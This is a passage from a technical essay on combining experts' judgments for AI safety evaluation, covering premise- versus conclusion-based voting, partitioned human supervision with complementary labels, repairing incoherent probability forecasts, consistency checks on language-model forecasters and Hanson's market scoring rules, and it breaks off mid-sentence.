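A group can avoid this problem by giving something up. For instance, it could accept only claims supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the judges, where k is the number of claims, counting a claim and its negation as one. Its verdicts would never contradict each other, but many claims would get no verdict. With three claims, the court would need the support of more than two-thirds of its three judges, which means all of them. They agree on none of the claims, so the court would reach no verdicts. A group that uses the premise-based procedure gives up systematicity instead, because only the votes on premises count.

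When specialists divide the premises among themselves, the group also gives up anonymity. The chemist alone decides the chemical premise, and the physician the medical one. No dilemma can arise, because nobody votes on the conclusion and verdicts on logically independent premises cannot contradict each other. Probabilities from different specialists can still be inconsistent, however, and then need a mathematical correction. The assessors lose a useful warning, too. In the court, disagreement between the two procedures shows that the case is close, but no such disagreement can arise when each premise has only one specialist.

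### How errors accumulate

If a conclusion rests on five premises and specialists judge each with 90% accuracy, all five judgments are right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, assuming independent errors. The figure would be 90% if the specialists always went wrong on the same cases, and 50% if no two ever did.

The verdict on a conclusion can be right even if a specialist misjudges one of the premises. Suppose the conclusion is true only if all five premises are. If two premises are false and a specialist wrongly accepts one of them, rejecting the other still leads to the right verdict. If each premise is independently true half the time, the verdict is right in 97% of cases.

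Somebody who always answered "no" would also be right 97% of the time, because the conclusion is true in only one case in 32. When the conclusion is true, the specialists recognise it only 59% of the time. If the premises are the five steps of an attack, they miss 41% of the attacks that would work.

Asking more judges about each premise would improve accuracy. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, which raises the chance of getting all five premises right to 87%. But this takes 15 answers instead of five.

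The same thing happens when an AI model does the steps. In an early test by EleutherAI, an open-source research group, GPT-3 solved nested arithmetic problems one step at a time. It got 66% right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. Dividing the problems still helped, since GPT-3 got only 15%, 4% and 2% right when it answered directly.

### Voting on the premises or the conclusion

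When judges can assess every premise, they have a choice of procedure. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) works out which procedure leads to the correct answer more often. Its example is a university department that should give a candidate tenure if and only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research. An odd number of voters assess both premises, independently and with equal accuracy.

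The table is for three voters, with each premise true half the time. The formulas come from *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz's shorter version of the paper.

| Each voter's accuracy on a premise | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, premise-based | 71.0% | 80.7% | 90.1% |
| Correct verdicts, conclusion-based | 73.4% | 80.9% | 89.1% |
| Good candidates recognised, premise-based | 42.0% | 61.5% | 80.3% |
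| Good candidates recognised, conclusion-based | 29.5% | 48.5% | 70.5% |

Premise-based voting does better in most of the cases that Bovens and Rabinowicz examined. Conclusion-based voting tends to do better when there are few voters, they are not very accurate and the conclusion is rarely true. A safety panel may well meet all these conditions. But conclusion-based voting does better there by rejecting more candidates, often for the wrong reasons, and it always recognises fewer of the good ones. Assessors who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a dangerous reply should therefore prefer premise-based voting, even where it makes more errors overall.

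The gap can become enormous in a large group. If hundreds of voters are each 65% accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right on each premise. But a single voter is right on both premises only 42% of the time, so there will hardly ever be a majority of voters who are right on both.

One drawback of premise-based voting is that the verdict can depend on how finely the group divides the question. Suppose an attacker could get past a defence only with technique A or technique B. One judge thinks only A would work, another thinks only B would, and a third thinks neither would. If they vote on each technique separately, they reject both, and the group concludes that the defence holds. If they vote on whether at least one technique would work, they decide two to one that the defence fails. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave this instability as an open problem.

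They also assume that everyone assesses everything. In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss instead let some judges assess one premise and others assess both, and assume that judges with two premises are less accurate on each. The best rule is then a weighted vote on each premise, where a judge with accuracy a has weight log(a / (1 − a)). With natural logarithms, the weight is 2.2 at 90% accuracy and 0.4 at 60%, so one judge at 90% outweighs five at 60%.

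This makes it possible to calculate when a panel should split up. Suppose three judges are each 60% accurate when they assess both premises. Their majority is right on each premise 64.8% of the time. If two of them instead take one premise each while the third still assesses both, their votes outweigh the third judge's, so splitting up is better if concentrating on one premise raises their accuracy above 64.8%. Terzopoulou and Endriss also calculated the best division for panels of 5 to 15 judges at various levels of accuracy, and it never had more than three judges assessing both premises.

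The model favours specialisation, but it has only two premises and requires the assessors to know how accurate the judges are. It also gives a reason to assign the premises instead of letting judges choose, because a judge who mainly wants a particular outcome could claim to have studied only one premise and so gain extra weight on it.

### Factored cognition

So far, the premises have settled the conclusion, but real questions don't always divide so neatly. Factored cognition is the idea of splitting an intellectual task into small pieces that people or AI systems can do without seeing the rest. Some tasks have natural pieces. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which people took ten-minute turns at a problem. One natural piece was a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in a single turn without understanding the whole problem.

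The research organisation Ought tried the idea on a task with less obvious parts. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge claims about a film review they had not read. An expert, here someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim and had to be at least 90% sure of its truth or falsity. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

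Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

People who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With the arguments, the judges together classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. They accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data. Under that rule, a step failed if roughly the most sceptical judge rated it below 23%. With the median judge and a 75% threshold, accuracy would have been 55%. A simpler version, in which quotations supported the claim directly, reached 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing the argument further helped.

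Ought also examined the nine false claims that a more lenient rule let through. In eight of them, judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The rest of the review showed that they were older, but the evidence was scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the rebuttal had room for about 200.

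Twelve true claims failed under the same rule, half of them because the evidence was indirect. For example, a critic may describe a film so warmly that anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell the critic liked it, but a short quotation doesn't show this because no single sentence says so.

Unlike Ought's judges, who lacked context, specialists lack knowledge of each other's fields. If each specialist reads only the relevant part of an AI system's reply, they may find every part harmless and miss a danger that comes from combining the parts. An easy precaution is to show every specialist the whole reply and ask each to judge only one aspect. This takes some extra reading time but doesn't require anyone to judge outside their field.

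### Partitioned human supervision

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give each specialist the whole question but ask only for an answer the specialist can rule out. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it is not heart disease. Machine-learning researchers call this a complementary label, which names an incorrect answer, whereas an ordinary label names the correct one.

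The method requires multiple-choice questions with K possible answers, where each answer falls in a different specialist's field. For every question, the evaluators choose one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the correct answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluators have an ordinary label, and if not, they can rule out one option.

The rejections are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the correct answer to any of those questions. Let A be the system's accuracy and q the share of rejections in which the system's answer was not the rejected option. If the system is right, its answer can't be the rejected option, because the specialist has ruled out a wrong one. If the system is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The specialist has rejected one of those at random, so the two coincide with probability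 1/(K − 1). Therefore

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four options and the system avoids the rejected one 93% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.93 − 2 = 0.79, or 79%. A system that guesses at random avoids the rejected option 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives it an accuracy of 25%.

The price is precision, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. The variance of the estimate from n rejections is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n ordinary labels. To match one ordinary label, the evaluators therefore need

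1 + (K − 2)/A

rejections. With four options and 80% accuracy, this is 1 + 2/0.8 = 3.5.

The evaluators can combine both kinds of label by weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. If they ask 120 questions with four options, about 30 specialists will say "yes" and 90 will say "no". At 80% accuracy, the 90 rejections are worth about 26 ordinary labels, which brings the total to about 56. With eight options, the total for the same 120 questions falls to about 27.

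### Medical, financial and training experiments

Yin and colleagues tried the method on two tasks that resemble work for a panel of specialists. An AI model sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease in one task, and Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries in the other. There were K − 1 rejections for every ordinary label. The table shows the estimated accuracy, with the average standard deviation in brackets.

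| | Ordinary labels only | Rejections only | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |
| 496 financial reports | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |

On the medical task, rejections alone gave nearly as precise an estimate as ordinary labels. They did badly on the smaller financial set, as the formula predicts. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, matching one ordinary label takes 71 rejections, and there were only 15. Adding the rejections to the ordinary labels still improved precision a little.

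The researchers then used rejections to improve AI systems. Two programs, ADAS and AFlow, searched for good workflows for an AI model, such as drafting several answers and choosing the most consistent one. They normally score each workflow by its accuracy on practice questions, but here they used rejections instead. The resulting workflows beat seven designed by people on graduate-level science questions, mathematics problems and the medical abstracts. The best ADAS workflows scored 47.2%, 88.1% and 67.8% on the three tests.

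These figures are for the better of two scores, q itself and the corrected estimate of accuracy. For ADAS, the choice of score changed the results by about four to six percentage points. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the greater variance of the corrected estimate. But the correction only rescales q, so both scores rank the workflows in the same order on any set of answers. The difference must come from how the programs use the size of the scores, or from chance. If chance can change the results this much, an advantage of a few points over a human design is weak evidence that a program's workflow is better.

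### Random assignment and reliable rejections

In these experiments, Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from the known answers instead of collecting them from specialists, so every rejection was correct and fell on a randomly chosen wrong option. The results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real specialists would meet its assumptions.

It matters that the rejected option is chosen at random, because people left to choose will pick something obviously wrong, whereas an AI system's mistakes are often plausible. The rejected option will then seldom match the system's wrong answer, and the system will look more accurate than it is. In the example with four options and 79% accuracy, suppose the rejected option matches a wrong answer one time in six instead of one time in three. Then q rises to 96.5% and the estimated accuracy to 89.5%.

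Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, found this sort of bias in crowd workers who saw an image with four randomly chosen labels and picked one that did not fit. For pictures of vehicles, they tended to pick animal labels. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) notes that people's choices were spread more evenly than those of AI models doing the same job. Evaluators who follow the protocol of Yin and colleagues avoid this bias because they draw the option themselves and the specialist only says yes or no. If one specialist covers two fields, the evaluators should draw a field at random rather than a person.

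Random assignment does not prevent mistaken rejections. The crowd workers in *CLImage* ruled out the correct label between 2.8% and 5.2% of the time, depending on the set of images. Partly because of these mistakes, one standard algorithm classified images into ten types with only 35% accuracy when trained on the workers' labels, compared with 64% when trained on artificial, error-free labels. Wang and colleagues found that mistakes did more damage than biased choices.

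Specialists should make fewer mistakes than crowd workers, but even a few mistakes would distort the estimate. Suppose each specialist in the four-option example fails to recognise 10% of the cases in their own field. About 3% of all rejections then rule out the correct answer, and the estimated accuracy falls from 79% to 72%. If the specialists fail only on cases that the AI system also gets wrong, the estimate is slightly too high instead.

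Mistaken acceptances become a serious problem when there are many fields. With 16 fields, a randomly chosen specialist is the wrong one 15 times out of 16. If specialists wrongly claim just 5% of the cases that belong to others, about 43% of the "yes" answers are false, even if they never miss a case of their own. Fields may also overlap, so two specialists could both reasonably say "yes". Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for biased and noisy labels, but to correct for errors, evaluators have to estimate how common those errors are, which is hard without some cases whose answers they already know.

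The method would be of little use for the table of 240 cells, because each cell asks whether a reply would give real help, and ruling out one of two answers is the same as giving the other. It would suit a related task with more than two possible answers, such as checking an AI system that sorts suspicious requests into the eight hazard areas. The six specialists cover all eight, so the assessors could estimate how often the system chooses the right area. They would not learn which requests it had put in the wrong area, except where a specialist happened to say "yes" or to reject the area the system had chosen.

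## Making partial probability judgments consistent

Specialists can contradict each other even when they answer different questions. Suppose one gives a 50% chance that an AI system can troubleshoot a virus culture, and another gives a 70% chance that it can both find the materials and troubleshoot the culture. They can't both be right, because doing both things is never more likely than doing either one. A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all belong to a single probability distribution, so these two are incoherent.

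Even one person's probability judgments are often incoherent. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the chances of simple and compound weather events, and no student's answers were coherent.

### Averaging with missing answers

Averaging the available answers to each question doesn't remove such conflicts and can even create them. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges who each skip one question:

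| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 |
| Q | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| P and Q | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Each judge is coherent, but the averages make "P and Q" twice as likely as Q because different people contribute to each average. Bob's 40% for "P and Q" commits him to at least 40% for Q, but he gave no answer for Q, so his opinion raises only the average for "P and Q".

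### Impossibility results for pooling

If every judge gives coherent probabilities for every event, a weighted average is coherent too. But it has other faults, and a pooling rule can avoid them only at a price. Suppose there are at least four possible outcomes, and the rule must turn any coherent opinions into one coherent opinion. Two conditions seem reasonable:

- The group's probability for an event depends only on the judges' probabilities for that event.
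- If every judge gives an event zero probability, so does the group.

Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner independently showed in the early 1980s that only weighted averages with fixed weights meet both conditions.

Averaging judges' probabilities can make two events look dependent even when every judge considers them independent. For example, two judges might agree that A and B are independent, but one gives each event a 20% chance and the other gives each 80%. Their probabilities for "A and B" are then 4% and 64%, which average 34%. But each event averages 50%, so the probability of "A and B" would have to be 25% for the events to be independent.

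The result can also depend on whether the analyst averages before or after taking new evidence into account. If both judges learn that B has happened, their probabilities for A stay at 20% and 80%, which average 50%. If the analyst averages first and then takes B into account, the probability of A is 0.34/0.5 = 68%.

A weighted average is certain to avoid either fault only if one judge has all the weight. So a rule that meets both conditions must make one judge a dictator if it is also to preserve any independence the judges agree on, or to give the same result whether the judges learn a fact before or after pooling.

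Geometric pooling violates the first condition instead. The analyst multiplies the judges' probabilities for each possible outcome, takes the nth root for n judges, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, each of the four combinations of A and B gets 25%, so the events stay independent and learning B leaves A at 50%. But the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. If two judges give A 20% and 80%, and the only alternative is "not A", the pool gives A 50%. If "not A" can happen in two ways and each judge rules out a different one, the pool gives A 100%, because any outcome that one judge puts at 0% gets 0% in the pool.

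All these results assume that every judge has assessed every proposition. Pettigrew (2022) notes in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* that most pooling rules don't cover judges who have assessed different propositions.

### The nearest coherent answers

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed a method that allows for gaps. Their coherent approximation principle replaces the judges' answers with the nearest coherent set of probabilities. If the judges stated q₁, q₂ and so on, the analyst finds the coherent p₁, p₂ and so on that minimise

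Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

If several judges answer the same question, each answer adds its own term. When every judge is coherent and has answered every question, the result is the ordinary average of their answers.

Suppose three judges say P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = 0.7. The last number should not exceed either of the others. The smallest adjustment that reconciles it with P(B), measured by the sum of squared changes, moves both to their midpoint, 0.6, for a total of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. This also removes the conflict with P(A), so the nearest coherent answer is 0.6 for all three.

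Repaired answers often lie at the edge of what is coherent, where they can imply things no judge suggested. For example, if A, B and "A and B" all have probability 0.6 after repair, neither event ever happens without the other. Analysts should not mistake such implications for expert opinion.

Squared distance comes with a guarantee that rests on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Whatever happens, the repaired answers have a lower total Brier penalty than the incoherent ones:

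| What happens | Penalty for the stated answers | Penalty for the repaired answers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Only A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Only B | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 1.10 | 1.08 |

The guarantee covers the total penalty but not the penalty for each answer. If neither event happens, the penalty for B rises from 0.25 to 0.36, because the repair moved a better answer towards a worse one.

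Which consistent judgments are nearest depends on how distance is measured. With absolute instead of squared differences, B and "A and B" could share any value from 0.5 to 0.6 and be equally near the original judgments. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, to merge experts' forecasts and to find the coherent beliefs closest to a language model's answers.

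### Repairing small groups of events

Three related probability judgments are easy to make consistent by hand, but large sets are not. Thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations of outcomes, and a full solution may need a probability for each.

Finding the coherent probabilities nearest to the judges' answers is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is deciding whether a list of logical statements can all be true together. An analyst could settle that by giving every statement a probability of 1 and checking whether the result is coherent. Finding the nearest coherent probabilities includes this check, so it is at least as hard.

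Predd and colleagues make the problem manageable by enforcing coherence on small groups of events, such as A, B and "A and B". Their program finds the nearest coherent answers for one group, leaves everything else unchanged, and moves on to the next. Since groups share events, making one coherent can make another incoherent, so the program cycles through them until the numbers settle. No step raises the total Brier penalty, whatever the true outcomes are.

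The program repaired 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds on a computer of the time, while an earlier method took hours. It was also nearly as accurate as an exact solution. When each judge's answers were repaired separately, the program's average Brier penalty was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for the exact solution.

The shortcut can miss conflicts that involve several groups. Suppose A, B and C each have a probability of 50%, and any two of them have zero probability of occurring together. The probabilities for each pair and its conjunction are coherent on their own, but three events that exclude each other can't have probabilities that add up to 150%. A combinatorial market maker avoids this problem because it keeps one joint distribution from the start, so its prices are always coherent.

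### Results from five panels

Predd and colleagues tested the program on forecasts from five panels. The judges were business students, other students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each judge assessed 34 randomly chosen events, of which 10 were basic and 24 were compounds such as "P and Q" or "P or not Q". The table gives average Brier penalties per answer, so lower is better.

| Topic | Judges | Original answers | Plain average | Each judge repaired | Whole panel repaired |
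|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.273 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
| Basketball game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.188 |
| Basketball game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.257 | 0.220 |

Repairing the whole panel reduced the penalty by 16% to 31%. In four panels, a plain average achieved most of this reduction, and the repair improved on it by only 3% to 7%. In the share-price panel, the repair was 14% better than the average. That panel had 30 basic events instead of 10, which allow 2,610 compounds of the kinds used, but the judges gave only 1,128 answers about compounds. Few compounds can have had many answers to average, so the links between questions mattered more. An assessment with few specialists is in the same position, provided its questions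 are linked.

The results are less favourable on another measure, the gap between the average probability given to events that happened and the average given to events that did not. In four of the five panels, this gap was wider when the program repaired each judge separately than when it repaired the whole panel. Some of the lower Brier penalty may therefore come from more moderate probabilities rather than from telling true events from false ones.

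*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) presents the method as a way to let judges choose which events to assess. The five panels don't test this, because the researchers chose each judge's questions at random. Each judge saw about 12% of the questions possible with ten basic events, or 1.3% of those possible with thirty.

### Giving coherent judges more weight

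The principle treats every answer as equally reliable, but analysts can give some judges more weight. In the three-judge case, if the judge who assessed B is given three times the weight of the one who assessed "A and B", both probabilities become 0.55 instead of 0.6.

Coherence weights are based on the distance between a judge's answers and the nearest coherent set of answers, so unlike performance weights, they don't require seed questions with known answers. A common formula gives a judge at distance d a weight of e^(−βd), where a larger β makes the weight fall faster as d increases.

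In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) applied weights to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 judges. Weights that penalised incoherence and weights that penalised deviation from the consensus both gave significantly more accurate forecasts than repair without weights. Penalising deviation from the consensus would be risky with six specialists, because the only one who understands a hazard may disagree with the rest. In a survey of more than 19,000 people about the same election, *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (Miller, Wang and colleagues) found that supporters of each candidate overestimated that candidate's chances, but these biases balanced out, an advantage that small panels lack.

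Karvetski and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) that adjusting judges' answers and weighting them by coherence could improve accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average. In the general-knowledge part, 58 students assessed four linked statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

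Linked questions help identify people who say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Someone who gives 50% to Armstrong, to Aldrin and to "either" is incoherent, because the first two should add up to the third. These answers are 0.5/√3, or about 0.29, from the nearest coherent ones, so with β = 10 this person's weight is 0.06, compared with 1 for a coherent judge.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to separate the effect of weighting from the effect of repairing the answers. They repaired everyone's answers first and then compared weighted with unweighted averages. Weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4%, in simulated groups of 100 drawn from the students. Most of the benefit from adding judges came with the first ten.

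The weights worked better when the linked statements were far apart in the questionnaire, because people who were guessing could not easily remember their earlier answers, while people who knew the answer stayed coherent anyway. Weights based on a judge's coherence on other topics helped very little. Coherence mainly indicates that a judge knows the particular answer, so analysts can't measure it once and use it as a general grade. Coherence weighting also gives full weight to someone who is wrongly certain that Aldrin was first on the moon and answers every question accordingly.

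For the assessors with 240 cells, asking four linked questions per topic would limit each specialist to five topics. If only one specialist has answered a question, and nobody else has answered a linked one, weighting that specialist's answer has no effect.

### Repairing each judge or the pool

An analyst can make each judge's probabilities consistent and then pool them, or pool them first and then make the result consistent. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, asks when the order matters. In his example, Amira assigns a probability of 0.5 to a flu pandemic and 0.1 to no pandemic, while Benito assigns 0.2 and 0.6, so neither judge's probabilities sum to 1.

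With squared distance, the nearest coherent probabilities for a pandemic are 0.7 for Amira and 0.3 for Benito, which average 0.5. Averaging first gives 0.35 for both possibilities, and the repair raises each to 0.5. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the repair rescales each judge's numbers to add up to 1. Repairing first then gives 0.54 for a pandemic, while averaging first gives 0.5. Pettigrew shows that the order doesn't matter when averaging is paired with squared distance, or geometric pooling with Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that it can matter with other pairings.

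His main results are for possibilities that exclude each other and together cover every case. With nested events, the order of combining and repairing judgments can matter even for averages and squared distance. Suppose one judge gives B 0.2 and "A and B" 0.4, and another gives B 0.4 and "A and B" 0.2. Averaging first gives 0.3 for each, which is coherent. Repairing the first judge's answers and then averaging gives 0.35 for B and 0.25 for "A and B". Repairing first keeps the first judge's mistake from hiding the second judge's view that B could happen without A.

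Pettigrew's 2022 paper raises another problem, which is that the coherent approximation can change when a judge states a probability that their other answers already imply. Suppose one judge gives three exclusive and exhaustive possibilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Another gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 and leaves out the third, which must then be 0.2. The coherent approximation is about 0.11, 0.46 and 0.43. If the second judge writes down the missing 0.2, it becomes 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35. Pettigrew proves that changing to another smooth measure of distance does not solve the problem.

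When a judge's stated answers don't settle the missing ones, one proposal is to fill the gaps with the least committal probabilities that fit the judge's evidence and other answers. The analyst then pools the completed sets. This method is meant for groups that must give a single joint answer, such as co-authors writing a paper, and it suits specialists less well. If a chemist gives an event 90% and a physician has no view, the least committal answer for the physician is 50%, and a plain average falls to 70% only because the physician doesn't know.

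### How errors spread

Enforcing coherence can make accurate answers worse. Suppose the true probabilities of A and B are 30% and 40%, and two specialists state them correctly, but a third wrongly gives "A and B" 95%. The nearest coherent answer is 55% for all three. This raises A by 25 percentage points, and the new figures may conflict with answers to further questions. If the third specialist had wrongly said 1% instead, the three answers would already have been coherent, so enforcing coherence would not have corrected the error.

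It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which specialist to believe. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a candidate with a forecast 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The repair changes both forecasts to 45%. This improves both if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the repair makes it wrong.

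### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Coherence is still a useful test because it doesn't require waiting for events to happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models on ten kinds of linked questions and measured incoherence by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if that party wins. The two bets cost $1.20 together and only one can pay out, so the forecaster is sure to lose at least 20 cents.

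OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, often failed simple consistency checks. In more than half of cases, its probabilities for an event happening and not happening were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%.

Some consistency checks were much better guides to accuracy than others. One tested whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equalled the probability of both A and B. Across forecasters, inconsistency on this check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier penalty on questions from forecasting websites, and at 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

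Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to pass particular consistency checks did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

Newer language models still give inconsistent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that coherence varies considerably between recent models, and that one model became less coherent when it forecast more assets over more days. A model's answers can also be consistent with each other and all be wrong. *Probability Contracts* (2026) therefore uses problems with exactly known probabilities to measure both the error that a model's answers share and their disagreement.

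Yuan and colleagues tried to improve coherence and accuracy by using the reasons behind each forecast. GPT-5.1, which could search the web, made the initial forecasts and then answered logically related questions written by another AI model. They then trained a smaller model to read all the answers to a group of related questions, along with the reasoning, and revise them.

On 1,587 test questions, replacing the answers with the nearest coherent set removed every inconsistency but reduced the Brier penalty by only 2.8%. The trained model reduced the penalty by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. Without the reasoning, it reduced the penalty by 2.7%. Some of the trained model's gain may come from having more forecasts, since averaging ten separate forecasts of the same event reduced the penalty by 6.6%.

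Human specialists can give reasons too, so if two answers conflict, the assessors can hold a Delphi-style second round instead of averaging them. This takes more expert time, but only for the questions with conflicting answers.

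## How a combinatorial market maker works

A combinatorial market maker is a program that accepts bets on any combination of outcomes and keeps one joint probability distribution over all of them. Judges bet against the program instead of each other, and every bet changes the distribution. This design prevents contradictions, so analysts don't have to repair the judges' probabilities afterward. The economist Robin Hanson (2003) proposed it in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* for questions whose answers somebody can eventually check.

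### Thin markets and conflicting reports

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. These markets can be accurate when many people trade. Hanson cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, whose forecasts of US presidential elections beat major opinion polls in about three-quarters of nearly 600 comparisons.

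Every trade needs a buyer and a seller who want to trade the same contract at the same time. If only one person knows something about an event, and everyone else knows that they themselves are uninformed, nobody has a reason to trade with that person, so that person's knowledge never affects the price. Hanson calls this the thin-market problem. Even several informed people may not trade, because one trader's gain is another's loss, and a buyer has reason to suspect that anyone offering to sell knows something the buyer doesn't.

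Today's markets are much larger, but most questions still get little attention. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the largest 1% of events accounted for 64% of trading volume. Combinations of events get even less attention. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) reports 11.4 million trades in combinations during one week on Kalshi, a US exchange, spread over 5.76 million different combinations, or about two trades each. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between buying and selling prices on the same exchange averaged 11.9 cents for combinations and 5.1 cents for single questions. Dealers there quote each combination separately, so a quote for "A and B" can even exceed the price of A.

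A scoring rule needs only one judge, so it works where markets are thin. But when several judges report on the same question, the sponsor has to pool their answers, and the impossibility results for pooling rules apply.

Hanson drew a diagram, based on conjecture rather than data, of how expected accuracy changes as the number of estimates per trader rises from one per thousand traders to 100 each. In the diagram, ordinary markets do better than scoring rules when many people estimate the same thing. As the number approaches one estimate per trader, trading nearly stops and the markets become much less accurate. Scoring rules still work there, but they become less accurate as each person has to make more estimates. Hanson's own method matches the better of the two throughout.

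With 240 cells and six specialists, there are 40 cells per specialist, far beyond the point where ordinary markets fail. At that ratio, Hanson's method should be about as accurate as a simple scoring rule. It also gives the specialists a single distribution that each of them can change and that connects their answers.

### Paying for improvements

Hanson's method is the market scoring rule, a scoring rule that judges use in turn. The program always shows a current distribution over the possible states, where a state is one complete set of answers to all the questions. Anyone can replace the distribution with a new report. If state i turns out to be the true one, the judge receives

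s_i(new report) − s_i(previous report),

where s_i is the score under a proper scoring rule. The judge can't change the previous report, so the way to maximise the expected payment is to maximise the expected score of the new one, which means reporting honestly. A judge who disagrees with the current distribution expects a profit from correcting it, without having to find anyone to bet against. The payment can be negative, so judges must deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss.

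The usual choice is the logarithmic rule, s_i = b ln(r_i), where r_i is the reported probability of state i and b is a positive number that the sponsor chooses. Suppose an event starts at 50%, one judge raises it to 70%, and another raises it to 90%:

| Payment | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, 50% to 70% | +0.34b | −0.51b |
| Second judge, 70% to 90% | +0.25b | −1.10b |
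| Total from the sponsor | +0.59b | −1.61b |

The score for 70% is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sponsor pays what a single judge would have earned for moving the probability from 50% to 90%. The total depends only on the starting distribution and the last report, however many judges report in between. If the event doesn't happen, the judges have made the forecast worse, and the sponsor collects money from them.

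The market maker avoids the pooling problem by taking the last report as the official answer. If one virologist believes 80% and another believes 20%, each expects to profit from undoing the other's change. According to Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), they stop when further changes become too risky for them. Ideally, they also learn from each other's bets and come to agree. Hanson concedes that people in conversation converge much less than theory predicts, and relies instead on the good record of betting markets. Most of that record comes from markets with many traders, so it is weak evidence about two virologists.

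### Prices and liquidity

Judges can also use the rule as a market, without thinking about scores. For each state, the program sells a contract that pays $1 if that state is the true one. If it has sold q_i contracts for state i and started from equal probabilities, the price of the next small fraction of a contract is

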